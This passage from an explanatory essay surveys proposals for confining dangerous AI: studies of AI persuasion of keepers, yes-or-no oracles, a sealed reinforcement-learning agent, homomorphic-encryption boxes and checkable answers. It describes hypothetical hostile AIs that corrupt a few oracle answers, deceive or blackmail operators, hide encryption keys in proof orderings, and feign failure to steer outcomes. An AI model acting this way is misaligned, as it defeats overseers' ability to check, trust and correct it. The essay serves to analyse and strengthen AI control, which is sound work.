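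Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It normally sent 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed it to human speed and about 55 words per reply, it did no better than the coached debaters. Limiting a model's output should therefore make it less persuasive, but will not make it harmless. The slowed AI was still as persuasive as the best humans in the study, though it wrote only about 350 words per conversation, roughly one 2,000-character page. A single page would probably be less persuasive than a conversation of that length, because it can't respond to the reader's objections.

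A message's persuasiveness depended more on how many factual claims it contained than on how many of them were true. People were also very poor at detecting when their partner had made things up. A keeper is probably wrong to trust their own sense of when the model is lying.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied more ordinary use by giving 3,160 people a chatbot. For some of them, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. As votes on a hypothetical proposal, the shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

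One reason for the difference is that the chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject. Even among those who did, the estimated effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The hidden arguments were short, and people who received more of them were no more persuaded.

Neither study tested anyone like a vault's keepers. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited online volunteers, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI and had little reason to resist. Keepers would know they were talking to an AI and would have training, and they could require several people to agree before any change, as Guillotine does with its seven administrators. Changing someone's opinion about housing policy is also much easier than persuading them to break a rule they are paid to enforce.

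A hostile model in a vault could influence its keepers more than the small effect that Velez and colleagues measured suggests. Keepers ask the model about the decisions they have to make, so it would not have to wait for a chance to influence them. It might also need to persuade only one keeper, and an average over thousands of people doesn't show how the most susceptible person would respond. Participants rated the secretly instructed chatbot as slightly more biased, but the difference was only about 0.12 standard deviations. An experiment would need roughly 1,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small reliably, so a vault with a few dozen staff could not do so by asking them how they felt about the model.

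In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), some of 3,208 Americans were warned before talking to an AI that such models can be instructed to persuade and may select their evidence. This short written warning cut the change in their views by about half. Also telling people which way the AI would argue gave no detectable further protection. Keepers would presumably get much more training, but nobody has measured how much the extra training would help.

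An AI's influence can also fade with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2. Keepers could therefore impose a waiting period before any irreversible decision. The follow-up came too late to show whether a week would be long enough.

### Oracles and a thousand yes-or-no answers

Restricting the output avoids relying entirely on the keepers' judgement. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, analysed the oracle, the question-answering AI from the first section. An oracle can't move money or operate machinery itself, but people may do these things on its advice.

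The most restricted sealed AI is an oracle that answers only yes or no. Suppose a government is planning a power grid and has reduced the design to 1,000 choices, each between two options, such as which of two suppliers should make the controllers for a substation. It asks the oracle one question about each choice.

The answers carry at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, which is less than a text message. The 70-billion-parameter model used in earlier examples has 560 billion bits of weights, so the answers could reveal less than two billionths of them. But together the answers select one of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible designs, and the country may have to live with that design for decades.

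A hostile oracle would need to corrupt only a few answers. It could answer 990 questions honestly and use the other ten to recommend a compromised supplier for the controllers at the ten most important substations. If the government had experts check 50 of the 1,000 answers at random, they would have about a 40% chance of checking at least one of the ten. They would need to check about 260 to raise that chance to 95%.

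Checking works only if the experts can tell that an answer is wrong. If two suppliers look equally good, the experts will accept either one, so the oracle can choose the compromised supplier every time without anyone disputing its answers. The government could prevent this by tossing a coin whenever its experts saw no difference between the options. But the experts would then have to assess all 1,000 choices themselves, which is most of the work they wanted the oracle to do.

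The limit on bits is still worth having because it leaves no room for a long argument and forces the government to decide on the options in advance. An oracle that can write paragraphs can suggest an option nobody had considered, which makes it more useful but harder to check.

### The boxed agent

An oracle is dangerous mainly if it cares what happens after it answers. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent meant not to care. It learns by reinforcement, which means that it chooses its actions to earn as much reward as possible, and it runs in a sealed room:

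1. A human operator enters, the door locks and an episode begins.
2. The agent and the operator exchange short texts. With each reply, the operator types a reward between 0 and 1.
3. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent scores 0 for any steps that were left.
4. The operator leaves with whatever the agent has written.

The agent tries to maximise only the reward for the current episode. It can't affect anything outside until the door opens, and by then that reward is fixed. Gaining money or power outside would therefore not increase its reward, even if the agent knew how to get them.

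This argument fails if the agent misunderstands where its reward comes from. It might believe that its reward is the number eventually stored in the computer's memory. It could then try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change that number.

Cohen and colleagues discourage such beliefs by penalising the memory they require. The agent considers many theories of how the world works, and each starts with a weight proportional to

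β^ℓ,

where ℓ is the amount of memory the theory uses to predict events during an episode, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 0.1, a theory that uses three more units of memory starts with a thousandth of the weight, other things being equal. A theory in which events outside affect the reward has to keep track of those events as well as the room, so it should need more memory.

They call a theory benign if, according to it, the rewards in an episode don't depend on anything the agent's actions in that episode cause outside. Their safety theorem is that, as β approaches 0, the probability approaches 1 that the agent plans only with benign theories from some episode onwards. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions during some of the early episodes.

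The theorems rest on several assumptions:

- **The truth is among the agent's theories.** To guarantee this, the agent has to consider theories that simulate the entire world, so nobody could run it on a real computer. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable".
- **Harmful theories need more memory.** Every sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign must use more memory than the true one. The evidence comes from ten simple simulated tasks, where programs for larger environments tended to use more memory. Cohen and colleagues present this only as a sign that people can test the assumption.
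- **The room is sealed and the computer is intact.** Their proposed room is a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage outside to block radio. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, explosives destroy the whole installation with the operator inside, a risk that they consider much smaller than a coal miner's.

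The safety theorem's biggest weakness is that it applies only in the long run. It doesn't give the number of episodes after which the agent becomes safe, and the keepers have to get through the episodes before that without a disaster. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knew enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world.

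It is also unclear how the result would carry over to current AI. The theorem is about an algorithm defined to maximise its reward in one episode. Developers train current models with rewards, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will try to maximise only its reward in the current episode, or try to maximise reward at all. In 2026 OpenAI's agents left notes that helped agents in other runs, which is hard to reconcile with each agent trying to maximise only its own score.

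Even if the theorem applied perfectly, the agent would still influence the outside, because the operator carries its answer out of the room. Suppose the operator asks for a cheap bridge and gives the maximum reward to a design that looks sound but isn't. The agent has no incentive to make the bridge collapse, but its reward doesn't depend on the bridge staying up either. It has an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can tell the difference.

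Cohen and colleagues think this kind of deception is not dangerous, because the keepers can discover it and try again. For example, in a later episode they could ask the agent for the best argument against the design. This is reasonable for a bridge, which engineers can analyse before anyone drives over it, but much less so for something that people couldn't test safely, such as a new organism. Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously, since the agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless it got a high reward. But the agent could act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

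### Running the AI under encryption

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposes confining an AI with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

In a toy example, a shopkeeper wants a stranger to add 5 and 7 without learning either number. The shopkeeper adds a secret 100 to the first and a secret 200 to the second, then hands over 105 and 207. The stranger returns their sum, 312, and the shopkeeper subtracts 300 to get 12. This method handles only addition, but the scheme Gentry describes in *Computing Arbitrary Functions of Encrypted Data* can handle any calculation, including running a program.

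With a scheme of this kind, the keepers could use a dangerous AI as follows:

1. They encrypt the AI and all the data it needs, and run it. Its answer comes out encrypted too.
2. They destroy the AI.
3. A filter program tests the answer while it is still encrypted. The keepers decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the answer passed.
4. If it passed, they decrypt what the filter allows them to see. Otherwise they decrypt nothing.

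In Christiano's main example, the answer is the code of a second AI, and the filter tests whether that AI is provably friendly to people. If it is, the keepers run it under encryption as well and decrypt only its message.

The encryption gives a strong guarantee about everything except the released answer. If the AI could detectably affect its surroundings while it ran, an observer could tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So as long as the encryption holds, radio signals, power use and timing would reveal nothing useful about what the AI was computing, whereas the physical defences in earlier sections have to deal with each of these channels separately.

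The guarantee holds only if the secret key stays well away from the AI, because the computer that uses the key may leak it through its own emissions. The encryption must also be unbreakable in practice, which nobody has proved. *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026) adds that homomorphic encryption is extremely slow. It recommends secure multi-party computation instead, which splits the data among several computers so that none of them can read it alone. The security of that method doesn't depend on a mathematical problem being hard to solve, but it fails if too many of the computers pool their shares.

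Encryption also hides the AI from the keepers' own monitors, so they would learn nothing about its behaviour except whether its answer passed.

The filter is the weakest part of the design. Yudkowsky, in a comment on Christiano's post, thought it very unlikely that people could verify a friendly AI built by a hostile one before they could build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano agreed that the filter was the weak point but said that checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. Yudkowsky is probably right about friendliness, which nobody has defined precisely enough for a filter to test, and Christiano is probably right about mathematics and software, where programs already check proofs reliably.

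### Answers that can be checked

Some answers are safe to accept from anyone. If a hostile AI is asked for the two prime factors of 8,051, it can reply 83 and 97, and we can check the answer by multiplying them. The only other correct answer is the same numbers in the other order. If the filter sorts the numbers and releases the result at a fixed time, the AI can only provide the answer or withhold it.

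Most problems have many correct answers, and the AI can choose among them. It can write even a machine-checked proof in many ways. If a proof has 20 independent steps that can go in any order, the choice among the 20! possible orders can carry about 61 bits. If the proof also has 50 variables, each with a different two-letter name, the choice of names can carry about 467 more. Together, these choices could hide two 256-bit encryption keys in a proof that still passes the checker.

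If the keepers only need to know that the theorem is true, the checker can delete the proof after reporting that it passed. If they want to read the proof, a program can first put the steps in a standard order and rename the variables. This removes the simplest ways to hide a message, but the AI still chooses the overall method of proof.

The AI's freedom to choose among valid answers matters more when people will build or run the one it chooses. Suppose the keepers ask for a bridge design and a proof that it can carry a given load. Thousands of designs may meet that requirement. The AI could choose one that needs a part only a single factory makes, or one that is hard to repair, and the proof would still be valid. The keepers can add requirements for cost and maintenance, but the AI still decides anything they forget to specify.

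Christiano's follow-up, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, describes a scheme meant to remove the AI's choice of solution entirely. The filter releases only one bit, at a fixed time, which shows whether the AI found a valid solution. The keepers first ask for a solution of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until an AI finds one. They then ask whether any solution of that length begins with 0, and work out the rest one bit at a time, with a fresh AI for every question. They end up with the shortest solution, or the first in numerical order if several are equally short, so no AI chooses which one they get.

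This works only if every AI tries its best. The filter can check any solution an AI supplies, but it can't tell whether an AI that supplies none really failed to find one. Suppose the valid three-bit solutions are 001, 010 and 110. Honest AIs would lead the keepers to 001. If the AIs prefer 110, the one asked for a solution beginning with 0 can pretend that it found none. The keepers then look for solutions beginning with 1 and arrive at 110. The rest of the design is meant to work whatever the AIs' motives, but here Christiano assumes that the keepers can reward each AI so strongly for succeeding that it would not sabotage its own answer to help the others.

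The same problem affects even questions with only one correct answer. Suppose the keepers give a sealed AI 100 open chemistry problems, each with a solution that a program can check. The AI could solve the 30 that would help someone make a weapon and pretend to fail on the 30 that would help people defend against it. Every answer it gave would be correct, and the keepers would have no easy way to tell which failures were genuine.
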